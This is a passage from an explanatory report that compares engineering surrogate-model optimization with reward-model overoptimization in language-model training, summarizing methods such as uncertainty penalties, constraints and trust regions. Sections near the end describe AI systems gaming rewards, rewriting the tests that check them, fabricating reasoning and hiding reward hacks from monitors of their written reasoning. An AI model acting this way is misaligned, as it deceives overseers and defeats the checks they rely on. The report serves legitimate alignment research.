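margin = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group average

An answer has a small margin if its advantage is slight or its features are unusual for the group. For an answer with a positive advantage, training then uses

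adjusted advantage = advantage − ε × feature distance

where ε is the size of the error in the weights that the method allows for. With ε = 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 2 keeps an advantage of 0.3. An answer with an advantage of 0.1 and a distance of 4 drops to −0.3, so training makes it less likely instead of more. For negative advantages the adjustment is upward.

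Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and general instructions, with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model rated each policy's answer above a human-written reference answer. Among the rival methods, BSPO changes how developers train the reward model, and AdvPO estimates uncertainty from the reward model's features and training data.

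| Task and policy | Starting policy | Ordinary training | Ensemble of three | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
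| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six tests and took about as long per training step as ordinary training. Its lead was largest where ordinary training did worst, and negligible on the 3-billion-parameter summarization policy. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summarization tests. But its three reward models were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, so the result does not directly contradict Coste and colleagues.

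The method doesn't replace the KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by win rate under the gold model. A developer without a gold model would have to choose them another way and might see smaller gains.

### Rewards built from a few factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model can give any internal feature a positive or negative weight, so thousands of small clues, some of them misleading, can add up to a high reward. Their version computes

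reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + …

where θ₁ measures how strongly the first factor is present in the answer and φ₁ how much that factor counts in general. None of these numbers can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero unless the preference data support them. The hope is that a factor such as length, which explains some human choices but misleads in others, will end up with almost no weight. Each number is also a probability distribution, which lets the model represent uncertainty.

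After training on 40,000 comparisons, a 2-billion-parameter model of this kind picked the preferred answer in 74.2 per cent of test pairs, compared with 68.8 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 69.9 per cent for an ensemble. On a separate set of questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 83.6 per cent, compared with 70.3 per cent for the ordinary model and 72.2 per cent for the ensemble. The gain shrank to half a percentage point when Duan and colleagues applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model that already had 93.1 per cent accuracy on a standard benchmark.

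Eisenstein and colleagues showed with 25 equally accurate reward models that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee resistance to optimization. Two other results are more direct evidence about resistance. On test pairs in which the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123, although nobody had told the model to ignore length. When Duan and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, the ordinary reward model led to overoptimization, while the new model's reward continued to track the gold reward.

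They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on a reward model of this kind. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model in 50 per cent of comparisons and the starting model in 22 per cent. Two human experts, who judged 50 pairs, preferred the trained model in 51 per cent and the starting model in 31 per cent. On standard tests, the trained model's score for following instructions rose from 72.8 to 78.2 per cent, but its score for common-sense reasoning fell from 77.2 to 74.7 per cent. The human comparison didn't include a model trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward model.

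### Beyond length and format

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) distinguishes four levels of reward hacking. The habits in these experiments, such as long answers and lists, belong to the simplest level. At the second level, the policy produces reasoning that looks sound but did not lead to the answer. At the third, it exploits the known biases of an AI judge. At the fourth, it interferes with the evaluation itself, for example by rewriting the tests that check its program, much as some circuit-design agents tried to alter the files behind their simulator.

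The survey traces all four to three causes. The first is compression. Developers reduce many human values to a single score, so very different answers can receive the same one. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally well, and the fabricated one is easier to write. The second cause is strong optimization, which pushes the policy towards the easier option. The third is that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training and may settle on shared blind spots. This account organizes the evidence but makes no numerical predictions like those of Gao and colleagues. It does suggest a limit to the methods above. An uncertainty estimate inside a reward model can flag a strange answer, but it offers no protection if the policy has altered the test.

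### Compared with the engineering penalties

Coste and colleagues subtract nearly the same penalty as the airfoil team, but use the variance instead of the standard deviation. The penalty helped in experiments in both fields, though in both the uncertainty estimate can be too low. The airfoil team could calibrate its penalty against the simulated drag of the training cases. Preference data record which answer was preferred, not how good either one was, so reward model developers have no true values to calibrate against unless they use a gold model.

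A penalty on distance from the training data is harder to carry over. The source critic of Yao and colleagues penalizes designs that look unlike the surrogate's data. The KL penalty instead measures distance from the starting policy, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that the preference data generally come from somewhere else. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting point and still write answers of a kind the reward model has rarely seen. It may also be penalized for moving towards answers that the reward model scores accurately. The source critic also scores each design separately, whereas the KL penalty averages over all answers, so rare, extreme ones can add little to it. AdvPO is closer to the engineering version because it takes the reward model's own training data into account. It beat ordinary training in five of the six tests above, once by only a tenth of a point. A critic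 that compares each answer with the preference data might do better still, but this is an inference from the engineering results, and none of these papers tests it.

SignCert-PO most resembles SmOOD, the detector developed with Bombardier, because both look for predictions that a small disturbance would change. SmOOD disturbs the design and keeps the surrogate fixed, while SignCert-PO considers changes to the reward model and keeps the answer fixed. SmOOD sends a suspicious design to the accurate simulation, so the engineers learn its true performance. SignCert-PO instead reduces or reverses the effect of a suspicious answer on training, without checking whether the reward model was right about it.

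## Constraints and restricted design spaces

Penalties for uncertainty, or for distance from the starting model, lower the score of a doubtful answer, but a large enough reward still outweighs them. Engineers often use a constraint instead, which is a limit the finished design must meet no matter how well it scores otherwise.

### Why an optimizer can trade a penalty away

Suppose air separates from part of a wing's surface during a hard turn, and safety requires the separated area to be no more than 4 per cent of the wing. The cruising drag, in counts (one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001), depends on the separated area s, in per cent:

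drag = 240 + (s − 8)² / 4

The wing with the least drag has 8 per cent separation, which is unsafe. An engineer could add a penalty of w counts for each percentage point of separation, s, so that the optimizer minimizes drag + w × s.

| Penalty weight w | Separated area the optimizer chooses | Cruising drag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 240 |
| 1 | 6% | 241 |
| 2 | 4% | 244 |
| 3 | 2% | 249 |

With a weight of 1, the optimizer stops at 6 per cent separation, because reducing it further would increase the drag by more than it reduced the penalty. With a weight of 3, the wing is safe but has 5 counts more drag than it needs. Only a weight of 2 gives the best safe wing. The engineer can't know the right weight in advance, because it depends on how much drag the optimizer can save by allowing more separation.

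A constrained optimizer works out the weight for itself. One common method minimizes

drag + μ × (s − 4)

and adjusts μ, the Lagrange multiplier, during the search. The program raises μ while the separation is above 4 per cent and lowers it when the separation is below. If μ starts at zero and grows each time by a quarter of the excess, it goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2, while the separation falls from 8 per cent through 6, 5 and 4.5 towards 4. A constraint therefore acts like a penalty whose weight rises until the limit holds. If the optimizer finds a shape that saves more drag for each point of separation, it may outweigh a fixed penalty, but the multiplier will rise to match.

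Engineers can also restrict the design space so that the optimizer cannot represent unwanted designs. Density filters exclude checkerboards, and MOJITO excludes circuits with untrusted connections. This method has no weight to tune, but it also excludes any good designs outside the permitted space.

### A limit on separated flow

Buffet, the shaking caused by separated airflow, limits the lift an airliner's wing can provide at a given speed. Aviation rules require buffet to begin at a lift at least 30 per cent above cruising lift, which leaves enough for a turn at a 40-degree bank. An optimizer needs hundreds of simulations, and simulating the shaking over time would make each one too slow, so Kenway and Martins constrained the separated flow, which a steady simulation can show.

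At each point on the wing, they compare the direction of the air next to the surface with that of the oncoming air. If θ is the angle between the two, cos θ is negative where the air flows backwards, a sign that the flow has separated. Each cell of the surface mesh then receives a value

χ = 1 / (1 + e^(20 × cos θ))

which is 0.006 at 75 degrees, 0.5 at 90 and 0.994 at 105. (Kenway and Martins also shift this curve slightly.) A plain count of separated cells would jump whenever a cell switched from one state to the other, and a gradient-based optimizer can't follow jumps. The constraint is

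(sum over all cells of χ × cell area) / reference area of the wing ≤ 0.04

The test aircraft was the Common Research Model, a benchmark design that resembles a long-range airliner with two aisles. The limit was set at 4 per cent, about 15 square metres on this aircraft, because that figure agreed best with a standard buffet test of the original wing. It also matched the rise in vibration that strain gauges had recorded in a wind tunnel at two speeds. Separation grows so steeply with lift that a slightly different limit would have put the start of buffet at nearly the same lift.

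Kenway and Martins then optimized the wing seven times. Each time, they kept it at least as thick as the original at 750 points, because a thinner wing has less drag but needs a heavier structure. They judged each result by its efficiency, speed × lift / drag, which largely determines how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel. The table gives the average efficiency over normal cruising speeds and the top 4,000 feet of altitude that each wing's buffet margin allows.

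| Case | Drag in the objective | Protection against buffet | Efficiency compared with the original wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | One cruise condition | None | −4.6% |
| 5.2 | One cruise condition and two near buffet, equally weighted | Drag near buffet counts in the objective | −0.5% |
| 5.3 | The same three, with two thirds of the weight on cruise | Drag near buffet counts in the objective | +1.1% |
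| 5.4 | One cruise condition | 4% limit | −0.1% |
| 5.5 | Five cruise conditions | 4% limit | +2.0% |
| 5.6 | Five cruise conditions | None | +0.6% |
| 5.7 | Five cruise conditions, with the optimizer choosing the lift | 4% limit | +2.1% |

The first wing reduced drag at its design condition from 249.5 to 240.9 counts. But its most efficient condition lay beyond the safe buffet margin, so no airline could have flown it there. Within the safe range, the wing did worse than the original.

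Adding drag near buffet to the objective helped. Case 5.2 raised the buffet boundary more than any other case, but it also added 2.8 counts of drag at the main cruise condition, and its most efficient region still lay almost entirely outside the safe margin. Changing the weights in case 5.3 gave a much more useful wing, but Kenway and Martins describe those weights as arbitrary and warn that they might not suit another aircraft. They prefer a true constraint because such an objective doesn't guarantee the margin, and where the margin does hold, the wing may have lost more cruising performance than necessary.

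The limit was not enough on its own either. In case 5.4 it kept separation down, but the optimizer still tailored the wing to a single cruise condition, as would be expected from Drela's rule about operating points. The clearest comparison is between cases 5.5 and 5.6, which use the same five cruise conditions and differ only in the limit. With the limit, the efficiency gain was 2.0 per cent. Without it, the safe range shifted into less efficient conditions, so the gain was only 0.6 per cent. All these figures come from simulations of one aircraft.

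### How an optimizer can get around a constraint

The standard buffet test would have been a poor constraint. As a wing tilts upwards, its lift grows almost linearly at first, then more slowly as flow separation spreads. Engineers extend the straight part of the lift curve, shift that line 0.1 degrees to the right, and take the point where the curve crosses it as the start of buffet. If an optimizer made the lift grow more slowly at small angles, the line would be shallower and the curve would cross it at a larger angle. The wing would then seem safe at higher lift, even though the separated flow had not improved.

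The original aircraft shows the same effect by accident. Its lift curve steepens before it flattens between Mach 0.81 and 0.86, and the test gives a later start of buffet than the separated area does. The curve was even less straight on the first optimized wing. Kenway and Martins also objected that the test needs at least two extra flow simulations and that engineers have to decide which part of the curve counts as straight.

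Their own limit is harder to manipulate because it measures the separated flow that causes the shaking, but it still depends on the solver. During optimization, they checked the limit with a more robust numerical scheme that slightly underestimates the separated area. When they recalculated the case 5.4 wing with the scheme used for the final results, buffet began a little too early. A constraint applies only to the computed quantity, so any error in the computation changes the actual margin.

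A constraint protects a design only under the conditions it covers. All seven optimized wings lost efficiency at low lift between Mach 0.86 and 0.88, where neither the objective nor the buffet limit applied. The loss was real rather than a solver error, and it was smallest in case 5.5.

Engineers often add a constraint only after a bad design has shown the need for it. Drela added limits on thickness and pitching moment this way, and circuit designers restricted long, narrow transistors for the same reason. Although buffet was a well-known danger, studies that optimized wings with detailed flow simulations had left it to be checked afterwards, or had added drag at other conditions to the objective, rather than constraining it.

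### Holding rewards at a threshold

Developers of language models have tried constraints too. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop a reward from rising past the point where it is useful. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched what the person in the transcript had said, and the other measured whether its intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. The trusted score was an average of several other automatic measures of vocabulary and variety.

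When they maximized either reward alone, the trusted score rose and then fell. They call the reward at the peak the proxy point. The two rewards are correlated, so the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks, and the researchers found it by fitting a surface to the results of several runs. Their best method then solved

minimize KL(policy ‖ starting model), subject to reward₁ = θ₁ and reward₂ = θ₂

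where θ₁ and θ₂ are the proxy points. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can be negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which reward is the goal and KL divergence the penalty. The policy has no reason to raise a reward beyond its threshold.

This method ended with a higher trusted score than ordinary PPO, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose the PPO weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when they trained three times as long. A version that only required each reward to reach its threshold did nearly as well, but the intent reward drifted past its proxy point. Maximizing both rewards below a ceiling worked less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

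The thresholds have to be accurate. Setting them 10 per cent too low made the trusted score level off early, and setting them 10 per cent too high let the policy optimize the rewards past the point where they help. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that needing a trusted score to find the right values is a weakness. They also adjusted the thresholds within a single run, using occasional checks of the trusted score, and got good results with much less computation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the constrained method to a language-model reward, and it also required a gold model to locate the proxy point.

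Other constrained methods maximize one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring a minimum for another, such as safety. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this approach as widely studied. The safety score usually comes from a second reward model that developers fit to human comparisons, so the constraint is also a learned estimate.

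This implies two differences from the wing, though both are inferred rather than tested in published work. First, unlike 4 per cent of a wing's area, a safety score of 2 has no physical meaning. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so developers have to calibrate the threshold against answers they have judged themselves. Second, the constraint normally applies to the policy's average score. If 99 answers score 1 and one dangerous answer scores −50, the average is 0.49, which would satisfy a minimum of zero. The buffet limit, by contrast, had to hold separately at both conditions that Kenway and Martins specified.

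### Removing one bias and strengthening another

A well-known fault of reward models is that they favour long answers, and the obvious remedy is a penalty on length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model with 8 billion, using

reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

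where a token is a word or part of a word. They ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop. With λ = 0, both confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, which indicates that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call the effect reward bias substitution. Length and a confident tone both correlate with high reward, so when length is penalized, the policy can still increase its reward by using a confident tone.

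Their explanation of why the usual tests miss this starts from how developers correct a reward model. They take a fixed set of answers, estimate how much the reward rises with length, and subtract that amount:

corrected reward = reward − g × length

The researchers chose g so that the corrected reward would not depend on length for this set of answers. A test on the same set will therefore show no length bias. But training moves the policy towards other answers, where the reward may depend on length and confidence quite differently.

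Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish between removing a bias, moving it to another feature, and correcting it so strongly that true quality falls. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. Part of the reason is that ranking accuracy ignores the size of the differences in reward. Suppose one reward model prefers answer A to answer B by 1 and another by 3. Both rank the pair correctly. But if the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the first reward makes A about 7 times as likely as B, and the second makes it about 400 times as likely.

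A review of 30 published methods for reducing biases in reward models found that none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved. The review proposes optimizing policies against the corrected reward and then testing the answers they write. It recommends using at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness along with the usual scores. Kenway and Martins similarly ran 400 to 500 flow simulations to map each finished wing's efficiency. The map for the first wing showed that its most efficient condition was unsafe, which its drag at the design condition could not reveal. Testers of a language model, however, have no list of conditions as short as speed and lift, and a bias can move to a feature that nobody measures.

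The training experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution happens but not how often. It also penalized length rather than strictly limiting it. A strict limit would not stop confidence from rising either, so the same substitution seems likely, but this is an inference.

### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but the share of reward hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

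Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent over the same run. A developer who counted the words would have wrongly concluded that cheating was becoming rarer.

The wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still of some use as evidence, though less than before.

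A KL penalty can have a similar effect without being aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces an earlier experiment on reward hacking with openly available models. When the researchers added the penalty, the model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning falsely described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that the penalty favours text the starting model would be likely to write, which would normally describe honest attempts. The researchers saw more misaligned behaviour on other tests without the penalty, so removing it was not a clear improvement.

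### Which limits on language a program can check

The buffet limit works because a solver can compute the separated area of any wing. Some limits on text are just as definite, but many of the most important are not. The examples below are inferences from the cases above, not experimental results.

| Limit on an answer | How developers can check it | What a policy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 300 words | A program counts them | Leave out a necessary warning |
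| Every quotation appears word for word in the source | A program searches the source | Quote selectively |
| The code passes a set of tests | A program runs them | Write code that works only on those tests |
| The final number is correct | A program compares it with a known answer | Guess, then invent the reasoning |
| No claim goes beyond the evidence | A person or a learned model judges it | Word the claim so that the judge accepts it |
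| The written reasoning is what led to the answer | No complete check exists | Give a plausible but false account |

For the first four limits, a program can check each answer individually and reject any that fails, however high its reward. Developers can also apply these checks after training, by discarding a failed answer and generating another. This comes close to a restricted design space, because users never see an answer that fails the checks.

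But an exact check covers only a narrow property. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues write that training against answer checkers and software tests can encourage models to guess, fabricate reasoning or misuse tools, because these checks don't cover how the model reached its result. The limit on a wing's separated area is also narrow, but separation directly causes buffet, whereas an answer's length doesn't directly determine whether it is clear or honest.

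The last two rows have no equivalent of the flow solver. If a learned model judges whether a claim goes too far, the constraint is a reward model with a threshold. A Lagrange multiplier will enforce that model's mistakes as strictly as its correct decisions. A policy trained under this constraint may learn to make more careful claims or to use wording that the model accepts.

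## Checking against a more accurate model during the search

A penalty or constraint is only as reliable as the model that computes it. Engineers who have a slower, more accurate model can use it to correct the fast one during the search. They must decide how far the optimizer may go between checks and what to do when a design does worse on the accurate model than the fast one predicted.

### Trust-region model management

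Engineers had long set such limits by intuition. In *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (1998), Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues replaced intuition with a rule from mathematical optimization. The optimizer may use the cheap model only inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the last design that the accurate model has evaluated. The region grows or shrinks depending on how well the cheap model has been predicting improvements. Each round has five steps:

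1. Correct the cheap model so that it has the same value and the same gradient as the accurate model at the current design.
2. Minimize the corrected model without moving further than a set radius from the current design.
3. Evaluate the resulting design with the accurate model.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement to get a ratio r.
5. Accept the new design if the accurate model rates it better than the old one, and otherwise stay put. Shrink the radius if r is below about 0.10, enlarge it if r is above about 0.75, and otherwise leave it alone.

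Suppose we want to minimize drag by changing only the height of a flap. At the current height, the accurate solver gives a drag of 250 counts, which falls by 5 counts for each millimetre the flap rises. The fast solver gives 200 counts, which rises by 1 count per millimetre, so an optimizer that relied on it would lower the flap instead of raising it.

One correction multiplies the cheap result by the ratio between the two models. At the current height the ratio is 250 / 200 = 1.25, and the two slopes imply that it falls by 0.03125 per millimetre. If h is the distance the flap has risen, the program uses

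corrected drag = (1.25 − 0.03125 × h) × cheap drag

At h = 0, the corrected drag is 250 counts and falls by 5 counts per millimetre, matching the accurate solver. The region has a radius of 2 millimetres, and the optimizer goes to its edge. The less accurate model gives a drag of 202 counts there, and the corrected drag is 1.1875 × 202, or about 240, so the predicted reduction is 10 counts.

The accurate solver then gives 248 counts, an improvement of 2 counts instead of the predicted 10, so r = 0.2. The program keeps the new design because it is better, but doesn't allow a longer step next time. It corrects the fast model again at the new height and repeats the procedure. The table shows what would happen with other results, assuming the program resizes the region by doubling or halving its radius.

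| Accurate drag at the new design | r | New design | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 238 | 1.2 | Accepted | 4 mm |
| 241 | 0.9 | Accepted | 4 mm |
| 248 | 0.2 | Accepted | 2 mm |
| 249.5 | 0.05 | Accepted | 1 mm |
| 253 | −0.3 | Rejected | 1 mm |

The prediction in the first row was also wrong, but the region still grows because the approximate model only has to lead the optimizer to better designs. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use the ratio r to choose the model, trying a more accurate approximation when r is low and one that takes less compute when it is high.

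### What the method guarantees

The search converges from any starting design to a stationary point of the accurate model, where the gradient is zero. This works because the correction in the first step gives the corrected model the right value and slope at the current design, which makes it nearly right close to that design. If steps keep failing, the region shrinks until the corrected model is accurate enough within it for a step to succeed.

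The proof assumes that the accurate objective has a lower limit and a smoothly varying gradient, and that the curvature of the corrected models stays bounded. Each step must also achieve at least a fixed fraction of the improvement expected from moving straight downhill. Under these conditions, the gradient converges to zero if the program requires a minimum r. If the program accepts any improvement, however small, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. The 1998 paper covers only problems without constraints.

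The proof holds even if the cheap model is inaccurate away from the current design. An inaccurate model slows the search, and in the worst case the method becomes an ordinary gradient search on the accurate model. But the stationary point it reaches may be only a local optimum, and the accurate model may be wrong about the real product.

Some accurate evaluations, including wind-tunnel tests and human judgements, don't provide gradients. *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) extends the approach to these cases with a trust-region method that doesn't need them. The method can use surrogates and rules of thumb to generate candidate designs, and it is still guaranteed to converge to a stationary point.

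### An airfoil and an amplifier

*First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization* (Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues, 2000) deliberately tested a difficult case. The task was to minimize the drag of an airfoil with a flap by changing the airfoil's angle to the airflow and the flap's height. The accurate solver included the air's viscosity and took about 21 minutes per analysis. The faster solver left viscosity out and took 23 seconds, but the drag it computed tended to rise where the accurate solver's fell.

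Correcting the faster solver at the starting design reversed the trend it predicted. The search then needed 3 accurate evaluations, compared with 14 for a standard optimizer, and took about 2.4 hours instead of 12. Drag fell from 171 to 148 counts. With only two design variables, the correction had little to correct, so this test can't show how well the method would work on a whole wing. In earlier tests, where both models used the same solver and the faster one had a coarser mesh, the method had cut accurate evaluations to about a third.

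Engineers can also correct a fast model by adding a difference instead of multiplying by a ratio. Li and Li report that corrections that also match curvature have worked better in tests than those that match only slope, but they take more computation and can be more sensitive to noise. Space mapping adjusts the fast model's inputs rather than its output. Its original form is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum of the accurate model.

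The engineering case most like a reward model uses a neural network as the faster, less accurate model. In *Trust-Region Method with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Analog Design Space Exploration*, Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on SPICE results and used it to choose component sizes for an amplifier. The program samples many random sets of sizes inside the trust region and picks the one the network predicts will perform best. SPICE then simulates that circuit, and the program uses the ratio of actual to predicted improvement to accept or reject the new sizes and to resize the region.

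This program met the specifications after 36 iterations on average, compared with 330 for the team's own version of Bayesian optimization and 8,565 for random search. PPO, which many reward-model experiments use, succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this method, because training doesn't make the network match SPICE's value and gradient exactly. The program restarts somewhere else if the search gets stuck and, like the newer sizing programs, stops as soon as a circuit meets the specifications.

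### Simulating promising and uncertain designs

A trust region keeps the search near one design, so it can miss a better one elsewhere. *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) describes a method that searches the whole design space, intended for problems such as car crashes, where one simulation may take twenty hours. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the errors of neighbouring designs as related. For each design, the surrogate gives a prediction ŷ and an estimated error s, which is zero at designs the engineers have already simulated and grows with distance from them.

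The program next simulates the design with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far:

expected improvement = (best − ŷ) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (best − ŷ) / s

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best drag so far is 240 counts. The surrogate predicts 238 for airfoil A, with an error of 1, and 243 for airfoil B, with an error of 10. The expected improvement is 2.0 counts for A and 2.7 for B, so the program simulates B first, even though B is probably worse than the best design so far.

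With the uncertainty penalty used in offline searches, the optimizer would choose A. Here it can try B, because a simulation follows immediately and will reveal any error in the surrogate that the optimizer has exploited. At worst, one simulation is wasted, and its result still corrects the surrogate around B.

The method still depends on a realistic error estimate, s. If the surrogate wrongly predicts poor performance in some region and s is too small there, the program may never simulate a design in that region. It may also end the search too early, because it stops when the expected improvement becomes small. Jones and colleagues therefore test the surrogate before the search begins. They predict each simulated design's performance from the others, compare the actual errors with the estimated ones, and transform the objective or change the model if the two disagree. The aircraft designs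 at Bombardier showed that a Gaussian process can assign no more uncertainty to its bad predictions than to its good ones.

### Savings that survive a finer mesh

The fast model and the accurate model can also be the same solver on different meshes. Kenway and Martins did this when they optimized wings with and without a limit on separated flow. They searched first on a coarse mesh, then continued from the result on a finer one. Searching on two even finer meshes would have taken too much computation, so they used those only to check the final designs.

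| Use of the mesh | Number of cells | Drag of the original wing, in counts |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 740,192 | 269.76 |
| Second search | 1,779,200 | 249.47 |
| Check | 5,921,536 | 234.87 |
| Check | 14,233,600 | 231.15 |

The coarse mesh was accurate enough to guide most of the optimization. For the first wing, the search on this mesh removed the shock from the upper surface. A weak shock reappeared on the second mesh, and the second search removed it too.

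That wing saved 8.6 counts on the second mesh. But the drag of the original wing differs by 18.3 counts between the second mesh and the finest, so the saving looks smaller than the error. It can still be real, because it is a difference between two wings on the same mesh. If T is the true drag and E the error that the mesh adds,

computed saving = (T_old + E_old) − (T_new + E_new) = true saving + (E_old − E_new)

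If the mesh adds 18.3 counts to both wings, the errors cancel and the 8.6-count saving is correct. If it adds 18.3 counts to the old wing but only 12.3 to the new one, 6 of the 8.6 counts come from exploiting the mesh error.

To find out which was the case, Kenway and Martins computed the drag of all seven optimized wings on all four meshes. The savings on the second mesh and the finest mesh differed by at most 0.63 counts, so the first wing still saves about 8 counts on the finest mesh. They explain that the false drag on a given mesh is roughly the same for every wing shape. The difference in drag between two wings can therefore be accurate even though the finest mesh was too coarse to determine the exact drag of either.

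This check took 1,009 processor hours for the first wing, more than the 900 hours of the two searches that designed it. It also can't reveal errors common to all four meshes, such as a poor model of turbulence.

### A trust-region ratio for reward models

Training depends only on differences between rewards, so an overestimate shared by every answer would cancel in the same way. But overoptimization occurs because the reward model's error grows as the policy changes.

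The KL penalty resembles a trust region because it limits how far the policy can move. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each update. Neither limit depends on whether people agree with the reward model. The penalty measures distance from the starting model throughout training, whereas engineers centre a trust region on the latest design they have checked.

A closer equivalent would work as follows. Developers save the current policy as a checkpoint, then train it until its KL divergence from the checkpoint reaches a limit, which serves as the radius. They give both versions the same prompts. The reward model predicts how often people will prefer the new answers, by averaging the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and people then make the comparisons. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement, so the ratio is

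r = (observed win rate − 50%) / (predicted win rate − 50%)

If the reward model predicts a 70 per cent win rate and fresh labels show 54 per cent, the predicted gain over 50 per cent is 20 points and the measured gain is 4, so r = 4 / 20 = 0.2. Under the engineering rule, developers would keep the new policy but not let it move further in the next round than it did in this one. If the labels showed 48 per cent, they would return to the checkpoint and reduce the limit on how far the policy can move. This procedure is an inference from the engineering method, and none of the language-model studies in this section tests it.

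The convergence guarantee would not carry over to reward models. Developers can make the reward model roughly right for the current policy by retraining it on new comparisons of that policy's answers. But people's choices don't directly show how quality changes with the policy's parameters. Developers could estimate that gradient from many labelled answers, and Alexandrov and colleagues note that the theory can allow for inexact gradients, but the estimate would be very noisy. Gradient-free methods become impractical with billions of parameters.

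### The cost of a reliable ratio

A solver gives the same drag each time it runs the same design, but a win rate depends on which prompts and raters happen to be in the sample. With n comparisons, its standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate. The table gives a range of two standard errors on either side of an observed 54 per cent, with the reward model predicting 70. The costs use Lambert's estimate of $1 to more than $10 for each human comparison.

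| Comparisons | Range for the win rate | Range for r | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44–64% | −0.30 to 0.70 | $100–$1,000 |
| 400 | 49–59% | −0.05 to 0.45 | $400–$4,000 |
| 2,500 | 52–56% | 0.10 to 0.30 | $2,500–$25,000 |
| 10,000 | 53–55% | 0.15 to 0.25 | $10,000–$100,000 |

With 100 comparisons, developers couldn't tell a harmful update from one that delivered most of its predicted gain. With about 2,500, they could show that r is probably above 0.10. Twenty such checks would take 50,000 comparisons and cost from $50,000 to more than $500,000. The NASA airfoil, by contrast, needed three accurate evaluations in total.

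Smaller steps make the problem worse. If the reward model predicts a win rate of only 52 per cent, even 2,500 comparisons barely distinguish a gain of the predicted size from no gain. The trust-region proof relies on shrinking the step until the prediction comes true, but with noisy labels the developers would soon be unable to tell whether it had.

Careless raters cause a different error. If raters choose the wrong answer a quarter of the time, a true win rate of 70 per cent is measured as 60 per cent. This doesn't distort r if the reward model learned from equally careless raters, because its prediction will also be about 60 per cent. But r will be too high if the new raters are more careful than the old ones, and too low if they are less careful.

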